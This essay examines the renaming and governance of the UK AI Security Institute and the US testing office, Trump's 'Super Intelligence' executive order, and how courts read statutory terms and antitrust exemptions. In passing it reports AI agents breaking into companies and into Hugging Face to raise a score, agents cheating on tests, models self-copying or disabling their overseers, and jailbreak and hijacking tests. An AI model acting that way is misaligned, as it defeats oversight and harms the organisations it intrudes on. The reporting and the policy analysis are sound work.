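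The institute's staff and funding grew. In February 2024 it had 23 technical researchers, and Hogarth hoped for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. It had more than 30 by May and over 100 technical staff in 2026. Budgets are harder to compare because the £100 million of 2023 was start-up money for a taskforce that also expected to spend on infrastructure and public services. The founding paper promised the institute the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided it could show a continuing need. In 2025 the government gave the institute £240 million, and its annual budget is about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. In October 2026 ministers announced another £120 million (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

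None of this proves that the new name attracted the money, since the institute was already expanding under the old one and the latest increase followed a summer in which AI agents had broken into real companies. But the renaming did not prevent the growth or displace the work on control. The same Budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). British ministers now use "security" for accidents that involve no human attacker.

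The official accounts of the change do not quite agree. Kyle told Parliament that the name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". The AI Security Institute, looking back on 2025, wrote that it had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit, reflected in our new name". The institute's published work fits Kyle's account better. It added a crime programme and dropped a subject it had largely stopped testing for, while the rest of its work continued and expanded.

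### The critics and the reply

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, objected to the AI Security Institute's new closeness to the defence ministry. Khlaaf (2025) pointed out that frontier models have cyber vulnerabilities and that adversaries can extract sensitive data from them. She feared that "under the banner of security" the AI Security Institute would give these systems "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" and approve them for military use before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry.

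The government provided an example in the same press release, which announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its Claude models in public services. At the time, the institute was testing Anthropic's models for danger. A separate unit had negotiated the agreement, but that unit and the institute belonged to the same department.

Other critics focused on what the institute would no longer do. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned" to see bias explicitly cut from its scope. He cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said that neglecting the problem could turn the public against AI, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, called the change a "disappointing downgrade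 of ethical considerations". He argued that if the government ignored the data companies use to train their models, it would leave decisions about that data to the most powerful internet platforms.

The best reply to Birtwistle and Dudfield is that the institute's work on the most severe risks continued and grew, and that hardly anybody else could have done it. Testing whether a model helps somebody build a weapon requires secret knowledge, which is why the founding paper argued that only governments can run such tests. Outside researchers can study a biased hiring system after its release, and regulators can act on what they find. With a few dozen specialists, the institute had reason to concentrate on dangers that nobody else could examine.

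This supports the choice of priorities better than it supports the department's account of them. The two schemes that Kyle named fund solutions to bias and encourage responsible adoption. As he described them, neither involves testing the newest models for bias before release, and the institute is the body with access to those models. Birtwistle's question about who would do the job therefore remains unanswered.

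Khlaaf's warning has held up less well, at least for civilian models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their latest models listed several vulnerabilities the British institute had found. A tester that simply approved every product would not have found them. Her concern about military systems is harder to judge because the institute does not publish the full scope of its methods. Her point about independence applies to all of the institute's tests, because it depends on the companies for access.

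### An institute without a statute

No Act of Parliament created the institute, and none appears to name it. The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of DSIT, a government ministry. Ministers set out its mission in 2023 in a command paper, a document presented to Parliament for information. The paper stated that the institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model.

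Ministers intended to give the institute statutory powers. At the end of its first year, MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* reported the 16 tests as an achievement "ahead of statutory powers". Two years later the institute still had no such powers. The dedicated AI bill that lawyers had expected from the Labour government never appeared, and in September 2026 there was no progress on it under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

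Also in September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban artificial superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines this as an AI system that can "cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, circumvent or subvert the human authorities responsible. The wording treats loss of control as a security matter without requiring a human attacker. It would cover an agent that disables the people in charge of it, if the damage were serious enough. But the bill is a private member's bill without government support, and such bills rarely become law.

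The government has chosen to amend an existing bill. On 12 October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to help protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks, including ways to identify and report serious incidents and near misses (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). He promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

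In November a House of Commons committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause high-risk training and prohibit a model's deployment. The committee identified ten weaknesses, including the lack of any legal power to gain access to models and of definitions of unacceptable harm, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The bill's proposed title uses both "safety" and "security", which avoids choosing between them but leaves the drafters the harder task of defining them.

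The institute's lack of a legal right to access models had just become a practical problem. In September 2026 reporters learned that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The institute said in a letter that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. By 12 October the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute had a far larger budget than the US government's testing office, but it relied on voluntary agreements for access.

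The institute's informal status also affects cooperation between companies. The founding paper noted that competition law can limit what AI firms tell one another, and suggested that the institute could be a "trusted intermediary" that passes on information responsibly. Companies that report a danger to a government office take less legal risk than companies that discuss it among themselves, but the arrangement does not exempt them from antitrust law. If the institute's staff relayed one developer's plans to another and both then delayed a product, a plaintiff could still ask whether the companies had reached an agreement through the intermediary, as with the shared auditor in Felstead's example. A later minister could also end the role at any time.

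A minister can change nearly everything else about the institute without asking Parliament. Kyle wrote "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute" in a written statement ten days after he had announced the new name in Munich. He also created a team, removed a subject and ordered a wider testing programme, and informed MPs by letter. Ministers can also choose the institute's leaders. In September 2025 they appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as interim director. A year later the government announced that Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, would become vice-chair (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)). By 30 November 2026 the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*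 (2026)).

A future technology secretary could therefore bring back the old name, restore the testing for bias, stop the research on loss of control or merge the institute into another part of the department. Parliament could question the decision and vote on the department's overall spending, but the change would not require a new law. No one could ask a court to hold the minister to the 2023 meaning of "safety", because there is no statutory wording for a judge to interpret. The minister would, however, need an Act to make a company hand over a model or to stop its release.

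## The US office and its three names

No Act of Congress established the American office either. Since January 2025, officials have renamed it twice and changed its director several times without needing congressional approval.

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI. Within days, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that develops measurement methods and voluntary technical standards but does not regulate AI companies. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the institute was supposed to assess the risks of AI, publish safety benchmarks and bring outside organisations together in a consortium on responsible development.

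Under Biden, the leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the new office and to follow the administration's testing guidelines, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the office ever since.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This withdrew Biden's instructions to the executive branch but did not close the institute, which the Commerce Department could keep running as part of NIST. The office kept its Biden-era name for another four and a half months.

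The institute's vocabulary changed before its name did. In March 2025, WIRED reported that NIST had sent members of the institute's research consortium an updated cooperation agreement. The new agreement dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST wanted from members and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". This is good evidence of which words officials wanted to avoid, and it suggests that work on fairness had lost official support. It is weaker evidence about model testing, which the institute did under separate arrangements with developers.

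### Lutnick's statement of 3 June 2025

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced the second name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), on 3 June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only in the office's old name, and "security" in about half of its paragraphs.

Lutnick gave the office some tasks that any government testing office might have, such as writing guidelines for measuring the security of AI systems, signing voluntary agreements with developers and coordinating with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. He also gave it tasks that concerned rivalry with foreign countries, which were to compare American systems with those of adversaries, follow "the state of international AI competition" and look for weaknesses in adversaries' systems.

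The office was also to lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick did not define "demonstrable". The more plausible meaning is that testers can show the danger in an experiment, for instance by measuring how much a model improves a novice's plan for making a nerve agent. If the word meant that the harm had already happened, biosecurity would be a strange example, since nobody had carried out a biological attack with the help of an advanced model.

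That reading does not exclude loss of control. Testers can measure whether a model can copy itself to another computer, and the British institute was already doing so. But American staff who wanted to justify such a test would have had to rely on the words "such as", because the usual worry in all of Lutnick's examples is what people might do with AI.

The tests exclude bias because they are for threats to national security, and few people would consider an unfair job rejection such a threat. The reason is not that bias is hard to demonstrate, since a tester can give a hiring system two applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the results.

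The office could examine a model's political opinions as a matter of security, provided that the model came from a rival country. Lutnick told it to look for "malign foreign influence arising from use of adversaries' AI systems". A Chinese chatbot that repeated Beijing's position on Taiwan would be an obvious subject, but an American chatbot that favoured one party would not. Seven weeks later Trump dealt with slanted American models through the purchasing rules in his order on "woke AI".

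Lutnick similarly mentioned backdoors (concealed ways into a system) and "other covert, malicious behavior" only in connection with adversaries' systems, although a model can mislead its testers even if no foreign government wants it to. But the statement's introduction refers more broadly to threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad", which gave staff some support for testing American models for deception.

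In the best-known passage, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had long operated "under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". The accusation is hard to apply to this office, which wrote guidelines, tested models with the developers' consent, and had no power to remove anyone's speech or keep a product off the market. Lutnick gave no example, so he may have been thinking of Biden's AI policy as a whole.

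Critics of the earlier policy more often describe "safety" as the cover for censorship. Lutnick instead named national security as the cover, but two sentences later he promised that American systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". A later commerce secretary could make the same complaint about his version of "security", so Congress would not protect an antitrust exemption from political suspicion simply by choosing "security" over "safety".

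The clearest addition to the office's remit was promoting American AI. Lutnick told the office to represent American interests abroad, to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help secure American dominance of international AI standards. The office therefore has to look for flaws in American models and also argue for those models overseas. Staff can do both, but foreign governments have reason to ask whether the promotion affects the testing.

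Not everyone who cared about AI risk objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit advocacy group, welcomed the attention to model evaluation and security vulnerabilities. Its president, Brad Carson, said the challenge was for lawmakers to give the office "sufficient resources and authority". Over the next year and a half, the lack of money and authority hurt the office more than its new name did.

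### What the staff went on doing

The office kept testing models and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. That month it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release and to carry out research on security. According to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the office had renegotiated its earlier agreements to bring them into line with the commerce secretary's directives. It therefore had agreements with more companies than it did when its name included "safety".

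Anyone who judged the office by its official priorities would have expected something else. In a presentation of March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for it:

- spreading AI through the American economy
- shaping international conditions in favour of American AI
- following the competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

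Only the fourth clearly calls for testing whether an American model is dangerous. Yet the staff included Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, and Transformer still described him in July 2026 as the office's head of AI safety.

The staff's publications were mostly technical. NIST issued guidance on the statistics of language-model evaluations and a study of the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after deployment. The office agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, evaluate AI before the government purchases it. Its researchers also wrote about how agents cheat on tests, a problem that became much more prominent after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get a better score.

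The office's assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, shows how its work fits the 2025 remit. In the assessment, published in July 2026, testers compared the model with the leading American and Chinese models. They also tried to hijack an agent built on it and used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safeguards. NIST (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 appeared potentially more robust against these attacks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. It warned that this offers limited reassurance, because people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get around the safeguards.

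A researcher at the old AI Safety Institute could have written nearly all of this. The reasons for choosing the model were different, since Lutnick had specifically asked for assessments of adversaries' systems.

### Intervention from the White House

In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run the office. The White House forced him out after four days. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes the removal to his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was then in open dispute. Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. The Commerce Department said then that it might name a permanent director within weeks, but the office still did not have one in November.

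The administration also restricted what the office could tell the public. In June, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told it to stop publishing assessments of models while they carried out an executive order Trump had signed the previous week. White House officials had already made the office take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. These details come from unnamed sources in the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal. The same sources said the office was still evaluating models internally. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work the office was already doing.

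The halt was partial. The Associated Press wrote in November that the office "has stopped publishing its research", and members of Congress had been asking about the missing reports since August. But NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, several weeks after the instruction, and by mid-November it had also issued a guide to preparing for and responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of "Super Intelligence". The restriction therefore seems to have applied mainly to assessments of individual models. An exception for Chinese models would make sense politically, though officials have not explained why they allowed the GLM-5.2 assessment.

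The office also had little say in the year's largest decisions. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June, Fall reportedly received a briefing on their capabilities, and his staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer concluded that these evaluations barely affected the outcome. Senior officials with access to the president, including the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff, had far more influence, even though the office was part of the department that issued the controls.

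Then, in the autumn, officials asked the office to report informally to part of the White House, according to two former government officials who spoke to the Associated Press anonymously. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions, so with only unnamed sources, the arrangement is less certain than the changes of director. If the account is correct, the office formally remained part of the Commerce Department while its staff also answered to part of the White House.

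Critics fear that political appointees could soften or bury findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others told the Associated Press that staff who worked closer to the president might gain influence and money. The second argument has some merit, since senior officials paid little attention to the staff's tests of Mythos. But this influence would last only as long as the president stayed interested, and the public cannot check advice given in private.

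Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, connects the new arrangement with the language of security. He argues that the administration presents decisions about model safety as national security matters that call for executive discretion and secrecy, and that this pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He has a point, because civilian laboratories can normally publish their findings but security agencies seldom do, and security officials who take charge of model safety may continue that practice. However, the immediate cause of the arrangement was probably Mythos, a model capable of carrying out cyberattacks, which would have drawn in the national cyber director whatever the office was called.

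The office's small budget makes it easy to push aside. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press. Transformer put the 2026 figure at about $15 million because it also counted half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising government technology. The British institute had almost six times that budget and more than three times the staff. Both estimates imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

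### Why officials could do this

The executive branch could do all of this without breaking or changing a law because no statute sets out the office's responsibilities. Federal law does not require developers to submit models to it, and other agencies need not follow its advice. A commerce secretary can rewrite its task list in a press release, as Lutnick did. His successors could just as easily restore the word "safety" or stop the testing.

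In late June 2026 the House science committee marked up the *AI Security and Innovation Act*. (In a markup, a committee debates and amends a bill before the full chamber considers it.) According to Transformer, the bill would write the office's existing work into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules then allowed. It would also commission a study of whether to move the office out of NIST. Some lawmakers had considered the departments of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth could conflict with a tester's duty to report unfavorable results.

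A more ambitious draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and give the office the job of licensing the private auditors who check AI models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations. The draft was unlikely to pass because it would have overridden state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats would accept.

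Neither proposal had become law by July. In November the Associated Press still described the office as one that the White House could redirect with an informal request. Legislation might not have prevented that, but it would have given staff and members of Congress a text to cite in objecting. It might also have kept the president from changing the office's legal name by executive order, as he did that autumn.

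### Executive Order 14434

Trump signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026) on 29 September 2026, the same day as the White House Accord. The Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints all four sections of the order.

In section 1, Trump argues that today's systems do "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence", so the older name no longer describes them adequately. The section makes it government policy to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" as far as the law permits. It also states that the government "will not acknowledge" the older terms wherever the policy applies. Read literally, this would require an official answering a company's letter about its AI product to act as though the company had used a different term.

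Section 2 requires agencies to use the new terms in correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and "other non-statutory documents". They need not alter existing regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants or historical documents. The table shows how these rules apply to some likely cases.

| Document | Must it use "Super Intelligence"? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
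| A new report on an agency's website | Yes | Section 2 lists reports and websites |
| A new invitation to bid for a government contract | Probably | It is a non-statutory document |
| A government contract from 2025 | No | Section 2 exempts existing contracts |
| A regulation from 2024 | No | Section 2 exempts existing regulations |
| A new regulation under an older statute | Arguable | Section 2 does not list regulations by name, and the statute may still use "artificial intelligence" |
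| An Act of Congress | No | The order covers only non-statutory documents |
| A company's annual report | No | The order binds only the executive branch |

New regulations would be awkward. An agency could write "Super Intelligence" throughout and explain in the first paragraph that it means whatever the statute calls artificial intelligence. That would work, but readers would need the explanation. They would also need one in any guidance that the Justice Department and the FTC issued about cooperation on AI security, if Congress passed an exemption that used the older term.

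For now, Section 3 gives "Super Intelligence" the same coverage as "artificial intelligence" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the U.S. Code, part of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), summarises that definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, and so influence real or virtual environments. Within the executive branch, the term therefore probably covers spam filters.

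Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human. The British bill to ban artificial superintelligence uses the word for a system that could overpower the authorities responsible for it. A reader who assumed either meaning in an American government report would misunderstand the report.

The last section consists mostly of standard clauses, which leave agencies' legal authority unchanged, limit the order to what the law and available funds allow, and state that it gives nobody a right to sue the government. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) advises companies that very little changes for them in the near future, since the order contains no penalty and imposes no duty on private parties. Trump used stronger language on 8 October, when he posted that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY".

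In late November Trump went further and announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, would soon make the new term mandatory. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), the SEC could publish guidance or have its staff question companies about their filings. Trump had changed his own administration's vocabulary with a signature, but a binding requirement for private companies would probably need a formal rule and an analysis of its costs and benefits. Companies could also argue in court that the government was compelling their speech, violating the First Amendment.

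### The third name

The testing office got its third name in the weeks after the order, between 2 October and 8 November. Wiley noted on 2 October that NIST had posted a notice that it was updating its communications to use the new term. By 8 November the Associated Press was calling the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and explaining that it had had another name "until recently". The new name does not seem to have come with a statement like Lutnick's, giving the office new tasks or a new account of its purpose.

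The office's web page shows how little else changed. In late November, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still carried Lutnick's task list from June 2025 almost word for word, including the focus on demonstrable risks and the search for malign foreign influence, with "SI" in place of "AI". The main other difference was that two references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory had become references to NIST staff. The page's address still contained the initials of the AI Safety Institute, the first of the office's three names.

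The 2026 change was much more superficial than the 2025 one. In 2025 Lutnick dropped "safety" from the name, added work on foreign competition and gave the office a promotional role. The third name changed only the term for the technology. Most of the White House's interference with the office's reports and directors happened before September, under the second name, so the office's loss of independence predates the third.

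The Pentagon followed on 13 November, renaming its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. The department promised that existing programmes, requests for bids and partnerships would "continue uninterrupted", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The office has a new logo and web address, and it still supports the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform. Three weeks earlier, the Marine Corps had told its personnel to use the new term in official writing. Under its guidance, "SI" covers the same technologies as the statutory definition of AI, and the rules on security, privacy, purchasing and responsible use stay the same.

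This guidance is sensible and more careful than most of what politicians have said about either word. It lets staff translate the new label into the old legal category, but it works only if that category stays the same.

### The proposed definition

Section 3 of the order may eventually move it. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to send him draft legislation defining "Super Intelligence" in federal law. The order does not require anyone to publish the draft, as Arnold & Porter points out, and none appears to have become public by the end of the month. Kratsios may have sent the draft privately or missed the deadline.

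Under the order, the draft definition must reflect the capabilities of "today's frontier systems", which Trump describes in section 1. Kratsios must also assess whether it should "modify, expand upon, or otherwise supersede" the existing definition of artificial intelligence, and propose matching changes to other statutes. Wiley expects him to build on his speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September, in which he praised AI's economic promise and opposed new international bodies to govern it. The speech is a good guide to the administration's policy but a poor guide to where a statute would draw the line between a frontier system and an ordinary one.

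If Congress defined "Super Intelligence" as only the most capable systems and kept "artificial intelligence" for everything else, the older laws would work as before. If it replaced the older term with the narrower one throughout the U.S. Code, laws that now cover ordinary software would no longer do so. The existing definition is used in the authorisations for AI research at NIST, the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department, among others. A broad replacement could instead subject companies' products to laws written for other products.

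Congress avoided both outcomes in Rosa's Law by stating that the new words meant the same as the old ones. Trump's order also starts with a borrowed definition, but then asks for proposals to change what the words cover. A company reading the law in 2028 would have to find out whether Congress had kept the old meaning or changed it.

Wiley warns of complications if federal wording diverges from the language of state laws, international industry standards and companies' own compliance programmes, nearly all of which use "AI". A developer with customers in several countries would have to use both sets of terms and make sure its lawyers knew when they meant the same thing.

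The definition of artificial intelligence in section 9401(3), which only Congress can change, became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill. Trump had vetoed the bill over other provisions, and Congress overrode him in the last weeks of his first term. Biden used the definition in 2023 in Order 14110, which Trump later revoked. Trump used the same definition in his 2026 order telling agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence".

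## How courts read a statutory word whose meaning has moved

American courts still apply laws that Congress passed a century ago, and some of the words in those laws are now used differently. How judges read such a word depends mainly on whether Congress defined it. They also apply a stricter rule when the word sets the limits of an antitrust exemption.

### Words that Congress left undefined

Judges give an undefined word the ordinary meaning it had when Congress passed the law. In *Wisconsin Central Ltd. v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court had to decide whether a 1937 tax on railway workers' pay covered stock options. The law taxed "any form of money remuneration" but did not define "money".

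Five of the nine justices ruled that the tax did not cover the options. In 1937 people understood money as a medium of exchange, and people rarely use shares to buy things. The majority also compared the law with others of the same period. A companion law on social security taxed "all remuneration", whether or not employers paid it in cash, and the tax code of 1939 distinguished money from stock. A 1938 regulation from the tax authority listed salaries, commissions and bonuses but not stock.

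A word with a fixed meaning can still cover new things. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, had no doubt that an electronic transfer of wages would count as money today because it is a medium of exchange, even if such transfers weren't common in 1937. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought the wording ambiguous. He pointed out that people once used cowrie shells as money and that employers might one day pay in Bitcoin. The justices could also split over the meaning of "AI safety".

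In *New Prime Inc. v. Oliveira* (2019), the Supreme Court interpreted a phrase whose meaning had narrowed. A 1925 law requires courts to enforce agreements to settle disputes by private arbitration, but exempts "contracts of employment" of certain transport workers. Dominic Oliveira, a truck driver whom New Prime classed as an independent contractor, sued the company over his wages. New Prime demanded arbitration, arguing that only an employee can have a contract of employment, which is how many lawyers would understand the phrase today.

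The justices unanimously sided with Oliveira because in 1925 the phrase usually meant any agreement to perform work. Dictionaries of the time treated "employment" as more or less a synonym for "work". Courts, Congress and state legislatures had all used the phrase for independent contractors, and the exception mentioned "workers", not "employees". New Prime found a few documents from the period that used the phrase in the narrower sense, but the Court called these "the vanguard, not the main body" of usage.

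Gorsuch explained that judges who gave old words new meanings would be amending laws without Congress and would deny people the settled meaning they had relied on. So if nearly everyone agreed on what "AI safety" meant when Congress passed a law, companies would have a good defence against a later administration that used the term differently. That defence would be much weaker if people already disagreed about the meaning when the law passed.

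In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the Supreme Court considered whether a 1964 ban on firing people "because of" their sex protected gay and transgender workers. Six justices held that it did. They assumed for the sake of argument that "sex" in 1964 meant only the biological difference between men and women. They reasoned that even under that meaning, an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but would keep a woman attracted to men, has fired him partly because of his sex. Few people in 1964 expected this result, but the majority said that judges apply the words Congress wrote, even in situations its members did not foresee.

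Companies could therefore claim an exemption for an AI danger that nobody had imagined when Congress passed the law, as long as the words' ordinary meaning at that time covered it. Later politics would matter little. Congress had considered several proposals to add sexual orientation to the 1964 law and passed none, but the majority called speculation about why they failed a "particularly dangerous" basis for interpreting an earlier law.

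*The Meaning of Sex*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, disputes this method. It notes that all nine justices agreed to look for the public meaning of 1964, and criticises them for failing to define "sex" properly or to explain how such laws should develop over time. It argues that long-standing statutes are inherently dynamic. This fits the history of the 1964 law, which courts only gradually accepted as covering sexual harassment. But that view is less useful to a company that must know what an exemption covers before it signs an agreement.

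### Words that Congress defined

When Congress defines a word, judges follow the definition even if most people use the word differently. Paul Somers reported suspected breaches of securities law to senior managers, and his employer fired him. Most people would call him a whistleblower. But as the Congressional Research Service explains, the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law on financial regulation, defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information about a violation "to the Commission" (the SEC). Somers had not gone to the SEC before he lost his job. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Act's ban on retaliation did not protect him, although an SEC regulation had interpreted the term more broadly.

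In 2024, the Supreme Court described statutory definitions as "virtually conclusive" in *Department of Agriculture Rural Development Rural Housing Serv. v. Kirtz*. Judges may depart from a definition only if applying it would be incompatible with the scheme Congress created or would destroy one of the law's major purposes.

Under this rule, the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence would keep its meaning even as usage changed. A judge in 2037 applying a law that used that definition would probably have to treat a spam filter as artificial intelligence, even if the public by then reserved the term for far more capable systems.

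Even a statutory definition contains undefined words. The definition of artificial intelligence in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* is limited to systems with "human-defined objectives" but doesn't explain the phrase, so lawyers could argue about whether it covers an agent that sets its own goals. A judge would settle the argument by asking what those words ordinarily meant when the definition became law in January 2021.

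The term being defined can also influence how judges read its definition. Carol Anne Bond spread irritating chemicals on the car, mailbox and door handle of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband, and the woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the international chemical weapons treaty. That law defines "chemical weapon" to include almost any chemical that can hurt people or animals, unless its owner has a peaceful purpose. Chief Justice John Roberts observed that, under a literal reading, a parent who thought of poisoning the family goldfish with vinegar would possess a chemical weapon.

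In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court rejected the prosecutors' reading of the chemical weapons statute. It reasoned that when a definition is so broad that it creates ambiguity, judges may consider the ordinary meaning of the term Congress was defining. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS reads chemical weapons statute narrowly, avoiding constitutional issue* (2014) quotes the passage saying that an "educated user of English" would not call Bond's act a chemical weapons offence. Justice Antonin Scalia thought the definition plainly covered what she had done. According to Marquette University Law School's *Bond v. United States*, he objected that no earlier decision had let ordinary meaning override the clear words of a definition.

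*Bond* is probably a narrow exception. The Court was worried that federal prosecutors were taking over a local assault case that belonged to the states, and the later decisions in *Somers* and *Kirtz* applied the statutory definitions as written. Still, if Congress passed an antitrust exemption that defined "AI security risk" broadly enough to include biased hiring software, a plaintiff could cite *Bond* to argue that no ordinary speaker would call such software a security risk. If the exemption also overrode state antitrust law, the plaintiff could add that Congress must speak clearly before it intrudes on the states.

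### What an agency's reading is worth

For forty years, judges who found a law unclear generally accepted any reasonable reading by the agency that administered it, so a new administration could change a law's effect by having the agency adopt a different reading. The Supreme Court ended this practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. It held that judges must find the best reading themselves and may not defer to an agency merely because a law is ambiguous.

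The decision removes one reason the definition might drift. If Congress left "AI safety" undefined, an FTC chairman could not bind judges to a narrower or wider reading to suit his own views. Judges may still find an agency's view persuasive, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the law passed and has kept to it. The officials in office when Congress passes a law therefore have more influence over its meaning than their successors.

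An early reading of a statute can later be abandoned. In 1965 the agency that enforced the ban on sex discrimination said employers could advertise men's and women's jobs separately and that doing so was helpful. The agency had reversed itself by the end of the decade, as the Supreme Court noted in *Bostock*.

Congress can still explicitly let an agency define a term. The Court cited, for example, a wage law that exempts people who provide companionship to the elderly and infirm and leaves the labor secretary to define the exempt work. Judges then check that the agency stayed within the limits Congress set and properly explained its choice. If Congress exempted agreements "for AI safety, as the Attorney General defines it by regulation", each attorney general could lawfully change the exemption, but only by following the procedure for making a new regulation.

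### Why antitrust exemptions get a narrow reading

In *Group Life & Health Insurance Co. v. Royal Drug Co.* (1979), the Supreme Court interpreted a 1945 exemption for the "business of insurance", a phrase Congress had not defined. A Texas health insurer had arranged for certain pharmacies to charge its policyholders two dollars per prescription and reimbursed the pharmacies for the cost of the drugs. Independent pharmacies sued, alleging price fixing.

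The Court held, five to four, that the exemption did not cover the arrangement. Insurance means spreading policyholders' risks, and the insurer had only found a cheaper way to buy drugs. The majority also relied on a settled rule that courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly. It was not enough that the defendant was an insurer and that the agreements helped it to provide insurance. An AI developer likewise could not assume that an agreement was "for AI safety" just because its safety team had negotiated it.

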